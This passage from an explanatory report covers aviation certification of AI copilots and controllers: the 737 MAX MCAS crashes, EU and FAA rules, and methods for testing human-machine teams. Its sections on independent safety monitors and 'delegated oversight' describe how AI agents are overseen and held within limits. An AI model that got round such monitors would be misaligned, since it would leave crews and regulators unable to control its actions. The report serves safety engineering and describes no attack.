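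The rule therefore makes the pilot a backup for the equipment. If a machine took over the crew's work, engineers would need another way to measure severity, since "significantly more work" means little for a computer. They would also need evidence that the machine could do what they now assume the pilot can do.

### Section 25.1302: equipment for the crew to use

Europe adopted section 25.1302 in 2007, and the United States followed in 2013. The section requires manufacturers to give trained crews the controls and information they need for their tasks. The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously, and the crew must be able to intervene in a way that suits the task.

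According to EASA, the rule aims first to prevent errors caused by the design, then to help the crew manage the errors they still make. It covers errors that a manufacturer can reasonably expect, "assuming the flight crew is acting in good faith", but not lapses of skill in manual flying.

In this arrangement, the equipment helps the pilot with a task. The manufacturer does not have to build equipment that detects a pilot's misunderstanding or questions the pilot's plan. An autopilot holding an altitude can easily meet the requirement for predictable behavior, but an agent that chooses its own detour might not, unless "predictable" can mean that the crew know its goal and what would make it change course.

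EASA considers section 25.1302 a valid starting point for AI that assists a pilot, and a base for further requirements where AI acts as a teammate. Air traffic control has no such base. The EU's main regulation on air traffic services requires providers to assess the safety of changes, including their human elements, but sets no human-factors requirements for equipment design.

### The 737 MAX: a response that crews did not give

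On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs with a new function called MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, and it could act again after the pilot countered it.

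Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as major. According to the NTSB's September 2019 report on the safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize the movement, pull back on the controls and trim away the extra force. If the movement continued, they would follow a memorized procedure and switch off the electric motor that drives the stabilizer. A US congressional investigation found in 2020 that Boeing had expected a response within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

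The assumption about pilots affected the design. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, certification rules would not have allowed a single faulty sensor to cause it.

Boeing had tested pilots' responses by moving the stabilizer in a simulator, without reproducing the sensor fault that would make MCAS move it. In both accidents, the fault also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the speed and altitude readings were unreliable. The crews had to work out what was wrong amid several warnings, none of which mentioned MCAS. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had no reason to know it existed.

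The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly, and the aircraft then dived. A day earlier, a different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. They switched off the stabilizer motor and flew on to Jakarta. The procedure could work, but the safety assessment depended on every qualified crew finding it.

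The Ethiopian pilots had more information, because the FAA and Boeing had issued instructions after the first crash. They did switch off the motor, but with the engines still at takeoff thrust, the plane was flying too fast for them to move the stabilizer with the manual wheel. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The NTSB and its French counterpart later agreed that MCAS had played a central part, but criticized Ethiopia's final report for paying too little attention to the crew's performance. The crew might have done better, but Boeing had no good evidence that an average crew would, and both points matter to a designer.

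The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020 after Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors, act only once per event and never command more nose-down movement than a pilot can counter by pulling back on the column. The FAA also required simulator training for MAX pilots. Unlike the FAA, EASA also allowed crews to silence a stick shaker that has gone off by mistake.

The wider changes dealt with the assumptions behind the design. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider all the alerts a fault could produce, and to develop better ways of checking how pilots respond. In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including information about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. In December 2023, standards committees at SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE,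 published new editions of the main guides to developing aircraft systems and assessing their safety, under which engineers record and check their assumptions. The FAA rewrote section 25.1309 in 2024, largely to deal with hidden failures and to align with Europe. Manufacturers can still assume that the crew will respond correctly, but they can expect to have to justify that assumption more thoroughly.

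Section 25.1302 might have exposed the problem earlier, since pilots cannot predict a function they have never heard of. But the US version took effect the year after Boeing applied for approval of the MAX, and the FAA normally judges a design by the rules in force when the manufacturer applies.

MCAS was scripted automation with no machine learning, so Europe's new rules for AI would not have covered it. Those rules therefore cannot replace better checks on the assumptions about pilots in ordinary safety assessments.

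### Europe's AI rules: what binds and what is still a draft

Human oversight is one of the requirements that the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets for high-risk AI. The European Commission's *Article 14* summarizes it as a duty to design systems so that people can oversee them in operation, to a degree that suits the risk, the context and the system's autonomy.

The EU AI Act applies to aircraft indirectly. Under Article 108, its requirements for high-risk AI "shall be taken into account" when EU bodies write aviation rules for AI safety components (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 108*). This duty falls on those bodies, so manufacturers will have to meet the requirements only as they appear in aviation law.

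The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, entered into force on July 27, 2026 (ERTICO, *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, 2026). It extends the duty in Article 108 to seven more articles of the EU's basic aviation regulation but keeps aviation's existing authorities and approval procedures (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the aviation amendments as minor and intended for consistency. The law also postponed the AI Act's own obligations for high-risk AI to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for safety components covered by other EU product laws, according to the European Parliament.

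EASA responded to the Act with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, published on November 10, 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that could later extend to other parts of aviation. An unofficial summary by the drone-rules website 120mAGL, *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, reports that the proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them. The proposal excludes systems that keep learning in service and those whose failure could be catastrophic. A machine that replaced a pilot would probably fall under the second exclusion.

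The proposal is general, and a second one is supposed to adapt it to each field. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets out the whole task, lists the regulations that may change, including those on airworthiness, flight operations and the licensing of aircrew and controllers. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the second proposal would come in 2026. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA listed its recent work on AI and included only the first proposal, so the second had apparently not appeared by then.

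| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Article 108 of the AI Act | Applies from July 2026 | Binding on those who write EU aviation rules |
| Special condition on machine learning | April 2022 | Binding on projects to which EASA applies it |
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Guidance |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Draft |
| Concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Draft guidance |
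| Second proposal, for each field of aviation | Planned for 2026 | Not on EASA's list in September 2026 |

Guidance can still bind a particular manufacturer through a special condition, which is an extra requirement for designs that the normal rules do not cover. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition that requires the applicant to show compliance with every applicable objective in the concept paper. EASA was already using special conditions in this way on certification projects in 2023.

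### What a machine teammate would have to do

The concept paper's second issue contains the most detailed official description of what a machine must do to work with a person. EASA wrote the following objectives mainly for collaboration, in which the person and the system share a goal and can reassign tasks:

| Objective | What the system should be able to do |
|---|---|
| HF-01 | Build its own representation of the situation, including the user's state |
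| HF-02 | Strengthen the user's awareness of the situation |
| HF-03 | Support shared awareness |
| HF-04 | Ask the user to cross-check a decision when procedures call for it |
| HF-05 | Detect a poor strategy in a complex situation, argue for a better one and act on a refusal |
| HF-06 | When something abnormal happens, share the diagnosis, cause, remedy and likely consequences, and respond to the user's arguments |
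| HF-07 | Detect poor decisions when time is short, then alert and help the user |
| HF-08 | Propose alternatives and support them with reasons |
| HF-09 | Change the division of tasks, or accept a change |

Cooperation, in which the system helps the user reach their own goal, requires less. EASA expects the system to give feedback early enough for the user to check or veto what it does.

These objectives go well beyond section 25.1302. A manufacturer who follows HF-07 has to build a system that assesses the pilot's decisions. EASA suggests comparing the likely outcome of a decision with the alternatives, and using signs such as stress in the voice to detect that the pilot may be deciding too fast. EASA accepts that nobody can judge a decision without considering what the person knew at the time. The objective is therefore hard to test, because a pilot may have a good reason that the system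 cannot detect.

HF-03 also carries a risk, because EASA wants the system to be able to change its picture of the situation when the user asks. On Air India 855, such a system could have accepted the captain's false belief that the aircraft was banking right. A safer system would record what the pilot believes separately from what the instruments show, and point out the difference.

Under another group of objectives, the system should explain itself clearly, in suitable detail and at a useful time, and give more detail if asked. For example, it should tell the crew before it lowers the landing gear, because this changes how the aircraft flies. EASA says that a user who trusts the system may accept less detail. But pilots who trust it too much have the greatest need for information they can check, so designers should be careful about adjusting explanations to trust.

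If the system talks, it should be able to detect that the user has misunderstood, stay quiet while others are speaking and tell the user what it cannot do. If speech stops working well, the system has to offer another way to communicate, such as a screen, rather than just being muted.

One requirement is that the system must warn the user of its own unsafe operating conditions in time for corrective action, which is nearly the wording of section 25.1309 of the aircraft certification rules. Even when a machine is built as a teammate, part of its safety case depends on a person taking over.

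Manufacturers must also record enough data to reconstruct how the person and the system interacted before an accident, including when their cooperation began to break down. Investigators of the crashes described earlier had to infer much of this from voices and control movements.

The objectives set few thresholds. They do not specify how many misunderstandings the system must catch or how often it may interrupt unnecessarily, so much will depend on the evidence that regulators accept. According to 120mAGL, the draft rule would require explanation, shared awareness, flexible division of tasks and error management, so it already includes the main ideas from the guidance.

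### Oversight without a person watching

EASA took comments until August 12, 2026, on the proposed third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to systems with a remote human or no human. This issue is the last concept paper planned under the agency's current AI program.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the paper's opening chapters, describes two new kinds of oversight. In remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent system does the watching in place of a person. Both are meant to satisfy the AI Act's requirement for human oversight.

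Remote oversight depends on the machine detecting its own trouble, which the Uber car in Tempe did too late. Delegated oversight avoids relying on bored or busy people, and an independent monitor may well catch more faults than a tired supervisor. But applying the term "human oversight" to a machine stretches its meaning, and someone will have to justify that in law as well as in engineering.

The essay also describes a proposed "net safety benefit". Certification has traditionally counted the harm a system could do by failing, but not the accidents it prevents. Under the proposal, a manufacturer that shows a system makes flying safer overall could meet a level of assurance one step lower, except for the most catastrophic failures. This is attractive for systems like Auto GCAS, which prevent accidents. The risk is that manufacturers would have to estimate the benefit before the system enters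 service, using assumptions about pilots like those that proved wrong on the MAX.

At the September conference, EASA advised other regulators that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested asking whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

### The American approach

The FAA has no equivalent of EASA's objectives for human-AI teams. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* proposes working within existing rules, starting with lower-risk uses and relying on industry standards where possible. It distinguishes AI that stops learning after training from AI that keeps learning. It advises against personifying AI and treats it as a tool for which people are responsible.

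The difference from Europe is partly in wording, since EASA also avoids attributing "awareness" to machines, but it affects what manufacturers have to show. An American applicant can make the case that a new system is equipment under the existing rules, while a European applicant with a collaborative system would also have to show that the system can argue, listen and share tasks. The American approach is quicker to apply to simple systems but gives less guidance on the systems where it is most needed.

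The FAA first approved Garmin's Autoland, an emergency landing system, for the single-engine Piper M600, and manufacturers have since added it to other types. Garmin did not have to show that Autoland flies as well as a pilot in every situation, because it is for emergencies in which nobody else can fly the plane and the alternative is usually a crash. It also follows fixed criteria, so the FAA can assess it much like other avionics. Neither argument would work for a machine that replaces a healthy pilot on an ordinary flight, because that machine would have to match the crew it replaced.

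In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed rules for drone flights beyond the operator's sight that would put responsibility mainly on the company, with an operations supervisor and flight coordinators instead of licensed pilots. This would reduce the mismatch between who is responsible for a flight and who controls how it is run. This arrangement is easier to accept for a small drone than for a passenger airliner.

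### One pilot at the controls

EASA also commissioned a study of whether airliners could fly with fewer pilots on duty. The study, led by the Dutch aerospace center NLR, considered "extended minimum crew operations", in which one of the two pilots on board would rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. It also considered having a single pilot for the whole flight.

A 2025 assessment concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show that flying with one pilot at the controls would be as safe as flying with two. The pilot on duty could fall ill or fall asleep unnoticed. Nobody would cross-check that pilot's actions, and a colleague woken in an emergency might need several minutes to think clearly. Toilet breaks would also be a problem if no one could take over.

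Airbus had studied the idea for the A350, and Dassault for its Falcon 10X business jet. Supporters argue that better automation and pilot monitoring could make up for the absent second pilot. The study does not rule this out, because its conclusion applies to present cockpits. Pilots' unions, including the European Cockpit Association and the US Air Line Pilots Association, welcomed the result as support for keeping two pilots at the controls. The unions have an interest in protecting jobs and the manufacturers in selling aircraft, but the study's main objections do not depend on either interest.

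The result is a failure to show equal safety, not a measurement of how much more dangerous such flights would be. For certification the effect is the same, because whoever wants the change has to prove the case for it. EASA has turned to studying how smarter cockpits could help two-pilot crews. Starting there seems sensible, because a machine could build up a record of catching errors while a second pilot is still there to catch any the machine makes.

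EASA's concept paper gives a virtual copilot for single-pilot flights as an example of collaboration. EASA has therefore described what such a machine should be able to do before anyone has shown that flying with one would be safe.

### Cars, ships and medical devices

Other industries have made different choices about when a person must be ready to act and who answers if something goes wrong.

UN Regulation 157, which many countries outside the United States use, covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while the driver does something else. The car has to check that the driver is available and ask them to take over when necessary. If they don't respond, it must bring itself to a safe stop, normally waiting at least ten seconds after the request before it begins to stop. Regulators can plan for a driver who fails to take over because a car can usually stop. Section 25.1309 often makes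 no such provision for pilots.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also makes the company behind an approved system responsible for how the car drives while the system is in control. During that time, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives, but must still respond to a request to take over. Such a rule could have put more of the blame for the Tempe crash on Uber, although the operator's job was to supervise a test car, not to ride in an approved one. US manufacturers, by contrast, certify their own vehicles, and no federal regulator approves an automated driving system before it goes on sale.

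For autonomous ships, countries at the International Maritime Organization have agreed on a principle closer to aviation's. Every ship should have a human master who is responsible for it, whatever its degree of autonomy, though the master may be ashore. The organization plans to start with a voluntary code and bring a mandatory one into force in 2032. Having a master ashore preserves the traditional chain of command, but if two ships need help at once, the master has the same problem as a supervisor of several air taxis.

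Under US law, some software that advises doctors does not count as a medical device if the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The law treats an informed doctor as a safeguard. But the experiments on AI explanations described earlier show that people often accept wrong answers even when they can read the reasoning, so a busy doctor who can review the advice may still miss its errors.

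In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist interpreting the images. The company tested the system's own decisions against expert readings in a clinical trial and accepted liability for its diagnostic performance. The task is narrow and a doctor still treats the patient, but the approval does not depend on a person catching the system's mistakes in detecting the disease.

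## How to test a human-machine team

The company behind IDx-DR could test the system by its decisions alone. An agent that shares the flying with a pilot needs more evidence to show that it is safe, because a pilot who misunderstands the agent can make its correct action dangerous. Engineers can look for hazards in the design, prove statements about a model of the team, check flights against fixed limits, or examine the machine as they would a trainee.

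### Hazard analysis: accidents in which nothing breaks

Many safety analyses start with a broken part and work out what would happen to the aircraft. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which researchers at MIT developed, also looks for accidents in which every part works. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that unsafe interactions between components can cause such accidents.

Thomas (2019), in *STPA intro*, describes a Learjet 60 that crashed in South Carolina in 2008. A tire exploded during takeoff, and the pilots tried to stop by commanding reverse thrust. The explosion had damaged sensors on the landing gear, so the computer treated the aircraft as airborne. It ignored the pilots' command and increased thrust instead. Many other factors contributed, but the control system worked as its designers had specified.

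STPA has four steps. Take the arrangement that EASA uses to illustrate collaboration, in which a machine controls an airliner's speed during the descent while the pilot controls its attitude:

1. **Define what must not happen.** The loss to prevent is a crash, and one hazard that could lead to it is flying too slowly.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The diagram shows who can command what, and what information comes back to them.
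3. **Find unsafe commands.** A command can be unsafe because someone gives it, fails to give it, gives it too early or too late, or applies it for too long or too short a time. Each entry has to state the context, such as "the machine extends the airbrakes when the aircraft is already slow".
4. **Explain how each one could happen.** Engineers then write requirements to prevent it.

In the last step, the cause of one party's mistake often turns out to be the other party's behavior. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) describes an operator who approves a plan for a group of drones too late, when it no longer suits the mission. One possible cause is that the software revises the plan so often that the operator never finishes reviewing it.

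### Extending the analysis to teams

Ordinary STPA examines one party's commands at a time, but in a team two commands can each be reasonable and still be dangerous together. The MIT group therefore extended the method, starting with a way to describe how the parties interact. It has seven structural dimensions:

- whether the parties are people, machines or both
- whether one is in charge
- whether their aims agree
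- how they are connected
- how they exchange information
- how fixed their roles are
- whether developers designed them together or they first meet in operation

The group also identified nine dynamics, which are things that teams do and that an analysis should consider:

| Dynamic | Example in a cockpit |
|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | Pilot and machine keep their pictures of the flight consistent |
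| Lateral coordination | They agree on a plan directly, without one commanding the other |
| Mutually closing control loops | The machine measures the distance to the runway and the pilot acts on it |
| Shared authority | Both can move the throttles |
| Transfer of authority | The pilot hands speed control to the machine |
| Dynamic authority | What the machine may do changes during the flight |
| Dynamic hierarchy | A different party takes charge |
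| Dynamic membership | A ground operator joins the team |
| Dynamic connectivity | The data link to the ground drops out |

Kopeikin and colleagues applied the scheme to 101 interactions described in writing about aerospace systems, including human crews, drone light shows and Auto GCAS. Interactions in systems not yet in service tended to involve more of the nine dynamics. The researchers caution that the sample does not represent all aerospace systems, but it suggests that designers are planning more complicated teamwork than engineers have had to make safe so far.

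### A gap and an overlap

Suppose that the airliner is now low and slow. Two commands matter: adding thrust, which would help, and extending the airbrakes, which would slow it further. The pilot and the machine can each give or withhold each command, so there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. These are four of them:

| Pilot | Machine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Does nothing | Unsafe gap: nobody adds thrust |
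| Adds thrust | Does nothing | Safe |
| Does nothing | Adds thrust | Safe |
| Adds thrust | Extends the airbrakes | Unsafe overlap: the commands work against each other |

If the aircraft can tolerate both parties adding thrust, only three of the 16 combinations are safe. In each, at least one party adds thrust and neither extends the airbrakes. Different combinations would be safe if the aircraft were high and fast, so every entry has to include the context.

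The analyst then has to explain how the unsafe combinations could come about. The gap might arise if the pilot presses a button to give speed control back to the machine, but a faulty sensor prevents the machine from taking it. The only warning is a small message, which the pilot misses, so neither party controls the speed. A suitable requirement is that whoever has a task keeps it until the other party confirms taking it, as pilots do when they say "my airplane".

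The overlap could arise if the pilot takes over by pushing the throttles forward. The machine releases the throttles but keeps control of the airbrakes, because its designers treated the two as separate tasks, and it continues to slow the aircraft as planned. The engineers could require that control of the throttles and airbrakes always pass together.

Timing can create the same problems. If the pilot releases the throttles two seconds before the machine takes them, nobody controls the speed for two seconds. The MIT method lists eight orders in which one party can start or stop a command before the other. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Three parties with three commands have 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The researchers wrote an algorithm that keeps the list manageable and automates part of the search.

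In *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin applied the extension to crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together and found causes that an earlier analysis of the same system had missed. This is one case, analyzed by the method's developer, so other analysts might find less.

STPA can produce more findings than engineers have time to examine. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025) identified 317 unsafe commands in planned UK operations with electric air taxis. The analysts examined the causes of the 110 they considered most important and derived 432 requirements, which they narrowed to 124 distinct high-priority ones. Existing aviation rules, policies or procedures did not cover 56 of the 124. This result is useful to a regulator, but it depends heavily on how well the analysts chose the 110, because they did not trace the causes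 of the other 207 commands.

The method does not estimate how often a hazard will occur, and it cannot find hazards in contexts that analysts do not consider. Standard questions about each exchange between person and machine can help. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) applies such questions to an imaginary assistant that recommends a landing order for aircraft. They include whether a small change in the input changes the recommendation and whether the controller can understand the recommendation in time.

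If the recommended order keeps changing, a busy controller might start to ignore it or accept it without understanding it. Designers could reduce the changes by having the assistant switch only when the new order is better by a set margin, such as two minutes less total delay. Thinking through such problems before building the assistant takes little effort, but only trials with controllers can show whether two minutes is a good margin.

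### Formal models: proving that the team meets its requirements

Once engineers know what the team must do, they can build a mathematical model of the team and prove that the model always meets those requirements. The proof covers every situation the model can represent, including ones nobody has tried in a simulator, but it misses any dangerous situation the model leaves out. Neogi and colleagues report that researchers at Iowa State University have adapted STPA to look for such omissions before engineers begin the proof.

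Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, modeled a pilot and a machine copilot together. The avionics company Collins Aerospace and the Florida Institute of Technology carried out the work for a NASA project on air taxis. In the main scenario, tall buildings disturb the aircraft's GPS signal. The machine compares the GPS position with positions from a laser scanner and a set of motion sensors. It counts a source as reliable if its position agrees closely enough with at least one of the others. If the source in use fails this test, the machine recommends another, and the pilot agrees or disagrees.

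They gave each part of the model a contract, a statement of what it guarantees to the other parts. The machine's contract includes not changing sensors unless the pilot agrees. The pilot's contract includes answering every message about an unreliable sensor. The software then proved nine statements about the team, including this one:

*If the team is using an unreliable sensor, then the pilot disagreed with the warning, or the sensor has only just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available a moment ago.*

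The proof shows that the team has this property if both the machine and the pilot keep to their contracts. Engineers can check the machine's side. The researchers did so by translating the copilot's program into a form that another proving tool could analyze, then running 50 checks across two scenarios. The pilot's side is an assumption. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can impose requirements on a person in this way, though the cockpit display can enforce some of them. For instance, it could disable the button for abandoning a landing when the aircraft is not landing.

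The work uncovered nine errors. Five were in the copilot's design. In one case, the copilot failed to register the pilot's answer about a sensor. It also recommended switching to another sensor without checking that the new one was reliable. Other errors were in the requirements, including the pilot's, and in the translation. One wrongly declared variable allowed "proofs" of statements that should have failed, so engineers have to be suspicious of proofs that succeed too easily.

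Even a correct proof depends on what "reliable" means in the model. Two sensors that are wrong in the same way agree, so the machine would count both as reliable and might reject another sensor that is right.

### What happens if the pilot does not answer

The obvious weakness is the assumption that the pilot always answers. When Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025) removed that assumption in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, the software immediately found a two-step sequence that broke the rule about unreliable sensors. In the first step, the sensor in use is unreliable, a reliable one is available, and the pilot says nothing. In the second, the aircraft is still using the unreliable sensor because the machine has been waiting for permission.

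No component has failed here, though the pilot may be too busy to answer. The researchers' simulated copilot can now change sensors by itself if the pilot has not answered within five seconds and the error is within a safety threshold. This closes the gap, but a pilot who looks up after six seconds may be surprised to find that the sensor has changed. Engineers would have to add the five-second rule and what the pilot knows about it to the model, then run the proofs again.

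### Learning when to warn a pilot

The researchers also let the copilot learn how large a position error had to be before a particular pilot wanted a warning. They set it to never warn about errors in the normal range and always warn about dangerous ones, so a pilot's preferences affected only the two levels in between.

The copilot learned by trial and error, receiving a reward of +1 when its decision to warn or stay silent matched the pilot's preference and −1 when it did not. These rewards changed the scores of two rules, one for warning and one for staying silent. Neogi and colleagues report that the scores settled at about 1.70 and −1.60 after roughly 35 of the 50 trials.

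Thirty-five trials may not always be enough, because the result depended on the scores the copilot started with. Different starting values or stopping rules could produce different warning thresholds. One likely reason is that a copilot whose starting scores strongly favor silence will seldom try a warning, so it has few chances to learn that the pilot wants one. The NASA paper describes deciding when to stop training as "more an art than a science".

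The "pilot" in these trials was also a script that always gave the same answer to the same error. A real pilot might welcome a warning during cruise and reject the same warning while talking to a controller. The copilot did give fewer false alarms in the trials when it could learn separate preferences for each type of error and phase of flight. But a pilot who rejects warnings because of fatigue would teach it to give fewer warnings, which is the opposite of what that pilot needs.

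The results published in 2025 are also hard to interpret because Ganeriwala and colleagues describe their scripted pilot's preferences inconsistently. They write that the pilot wanted warnings only at the higher of the two middle levels, but their table of preferences lists a GPS warning at the lower level and not at the higher one. The experiment shows that a copilot can learn a preference within safe limits, but it doesn't show that the copilot would learn the right preference from a person.

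### A monitor that checks both pilot and machine

It may be impossible to prove much about an agent that relies on a large neural network. In a 2018 study for NASA, Alves and colleagues proposed adding a separate monitor that checks both the pilot and the machine against a simple model of safe flight. The monitor does not need information about why either of them acts. Engineers can keep it simple enough to verify thoroughly, even if they cannot verify the agent.

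A monitor of this kind repeatedly measures the aircraft's state, predicts its path, and calculates whether it still has a safe way out. If the margin becomes too small, the monitor warns the crew, blocks the command or starts a recovery. Auto GCAS works in a similar way for one danger, collision with the ground.

Consider an aircraft descending toward flat ground. The height it needs to level off is:

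height needed = (sink rate × delay) + sink rate² ÷ (2 × upward acceleration)

Suppose an aircraft is sinking at 50 feet per second (3,000 feet per minute) and can accelerate upward at 10 feet per second squared, about a third of gravity. Once the recovery starts, it needs 125 feet to stop descending. If the monitor starts the recovery itself after one second, the aircraft sinks 50 feet first and needs 175 feet in total. If the monitor warns the pilot and allows five seconds for a response, the aircraft sinks 250 feet first and needs 375. The monitor's limit therefore depends on an assumption about how quickly the pilot responds, even though the monitor contains no model of what the pilot believes.

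Allowing for a slow pilot can also cause unnecessary warnings. On a normal approach, an aircraft sinks at about 700 feet per minute, or 12 feet per second. With a five-second allowance, the formula requires about 67 feet of height, so the monitor would sound a warning on every landing. The designers would have to change the limit for landing, and each exception makes the model more complicated.

A monitor can catch mistakes that nobody foresaw, because it checks only where the aircraft is heading. But it covers only the dangers in its model. It might accept a perfectly flown route that uses up all the fuel, or one that takes a sick passenger to an airport with no hospital nearby. It also needs good measurements, preferably from sensors the agent does not use. On Air France 447, a monitor that relied on the blocked airspeed probes would have lost reliable airspeed data when the autopilot did.

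Giving a monitor power over the pilot is harder to justify than giving it power over the machine. In 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 lost both engines, and the crew landed on the Hudson River, saving everyone aboard. A monitor that treated any descent toward water as unsafe would have flagged the best option they had. It may be better for a monitor to block the machine but only warn the pilot, except in narrow cases like those Auto GCAS handles.

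During testing, engineers can have the monitor record problems without intervening. They could then compare two versions of an agent by how often crews approach the limits with each. The record includes near misses that neither the pilot nor the agent could report afterward because neither noticed them.

Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) developed a similar approach for spacecraft in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*. They describe a "trust gap" in which nobody trusts a new system enough to test it extensively in space, but people need those tests before they can trust it. They first test the software in simulation, then on the processor that will fly, then with real sensors and motors, and finally with robots that imitate the spacecraft's motion. In flight, one set of monitors checks the neural network for signs that it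 is about to perform badly, and another enforces hard limits.

At each stage of ground testing, Hobbs and colleagues let the software's decisions affect what happens next. Engineers have often tested spacecraft software on recorded data instead, which doesn't change in response to those decisions. Similarly, if engineers test a machine copilot on a recording of a pilot, they can check what the copilot does but not whether it would confuse the pilot. The spacecraft framework leaves the testing of collaboration to later work.

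### Machine Basic Training: examining an agent like a trainee

Regulators judge people partly by watching them work, and researchers in Britain have tried judging machines the same way. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes "Machine Basic Training", an adaptation of the first course that trainee controllers take at NATS, the company that runs most of the UK's air traffic control. NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute developed it as part of Project Bluebird.

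The course for human trainees lasts five months. They study in a classroom and work through about 30 simulator exercises in an invented airspace called Medway, giving spoken instructions to people who play the pilots. Instructors grade the trainees on six competencies: safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors. UK regulations set what the course must cover.

The researchers rebuilt the exercises in their own simulator. Agents can practice on the training exercises as often as their developers like, but the examination exercises stay hidden, as they do for trainees. In each examination, an agent controls traffic in three 30-minute exercises. An instructor watches, grades each competency on a four-point scale and writes a report explaining the grades. A certified assessor then reads all the reports and decides whether each competency is satisfactory. To pass,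 a candidate must be satisfactory in every competency.

Two prototypes took the examination. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew up with the help of expert controllers. Falcon searches for a set of flight paths that is safe and efficient. Hawk took the examination again after its developers had revised it. The table shows whether the assessor judged each competency satisfactory:

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
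|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neither agent passed, although the assessors wrote that both kept aircraft the required distance apart, which in this course is five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. The assessors also expected the agents to *ensure* separation, as a controller must, by giving instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if the controller said nothing further and a pilot responded slowly or the wind changed.

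For instance, suppose one aircraft has to climb through the level of another. A controller might predict that they will miss each other and clear the first to climb all the way. The safer method is to stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the two have passed. The aircraft might end up equally far apart either way, so a computer that counted only collisions and near misses would score both methods equally. The assessors noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation by Hawk, and several such situations with Falcon.

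The developers learned what to fix from the expert examiners' reports. In January, Hawk failed to get three aircraft to the agreed height before they left its airspace, and one missed by so much that it affected two other sectors. After the revisions, every aircraft reached its agreed height. The developers had also changed Hawk to detect conflicts earlier, and the examiners noticed better planning.

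Examiners do not always agree, so the researchers had at least seven instructors grade each of 19 recorded runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. Agreement among the instructors was 0.64, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and was about the same for agents as for trainees. That is high enough for the grades to be useful, though a borderline result could still depend on which instructors graded the run.

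The examination was small, with three exercises totalling 90 minutes of traffic, and Hawk apparently faced the same three both times. Its developers had not seen the exercises, but they had read detailed reports of what went wrong in them, so some of the improvement may be specific to those exercises. Testing Hawk on new exercises would show whether it had become better at the job in general. The results are also weak evidence of what other AI systems could do, since both candidates were early prototypes.

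### Competence or teamwork?

Machine Basic Training is a more realistic test of whether an agent can control traffic than most research has used, but it does not measure whether the agent can work with anyone. The researchers left communication and human factors out of the examination. Agents sent instructions in a fixed text format, the simulator accepted several at once, and agreements with neighboring sectors were already in place. An agent therefore did not have to speak clearly, negotiate with another controller or check that a pilot had repeated an instruction correctly.

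The "human in the loop" in the paper's title is an examiner, and no controller shared the work with Hawk or Falcon. This was a reasonable way to start, because an agent that cannot keep aircraft safely apart is not ready to work with a controller. Carvell and colleagues plan to eventually adapt the human-factors part of the course for machines. But if an agent later passes, that would not be evidence that it and a controller will be safe together.

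Even with the missing parts of the course restored, a license-style check for machines would need more exercises than the human version, including some designed around the ways machines fail. People who design a course for humans can assume a lot about trainees, such as that they will notice when a colleague is confused. Good results in a few exercises are also weaker evidence for a machine than for a person.

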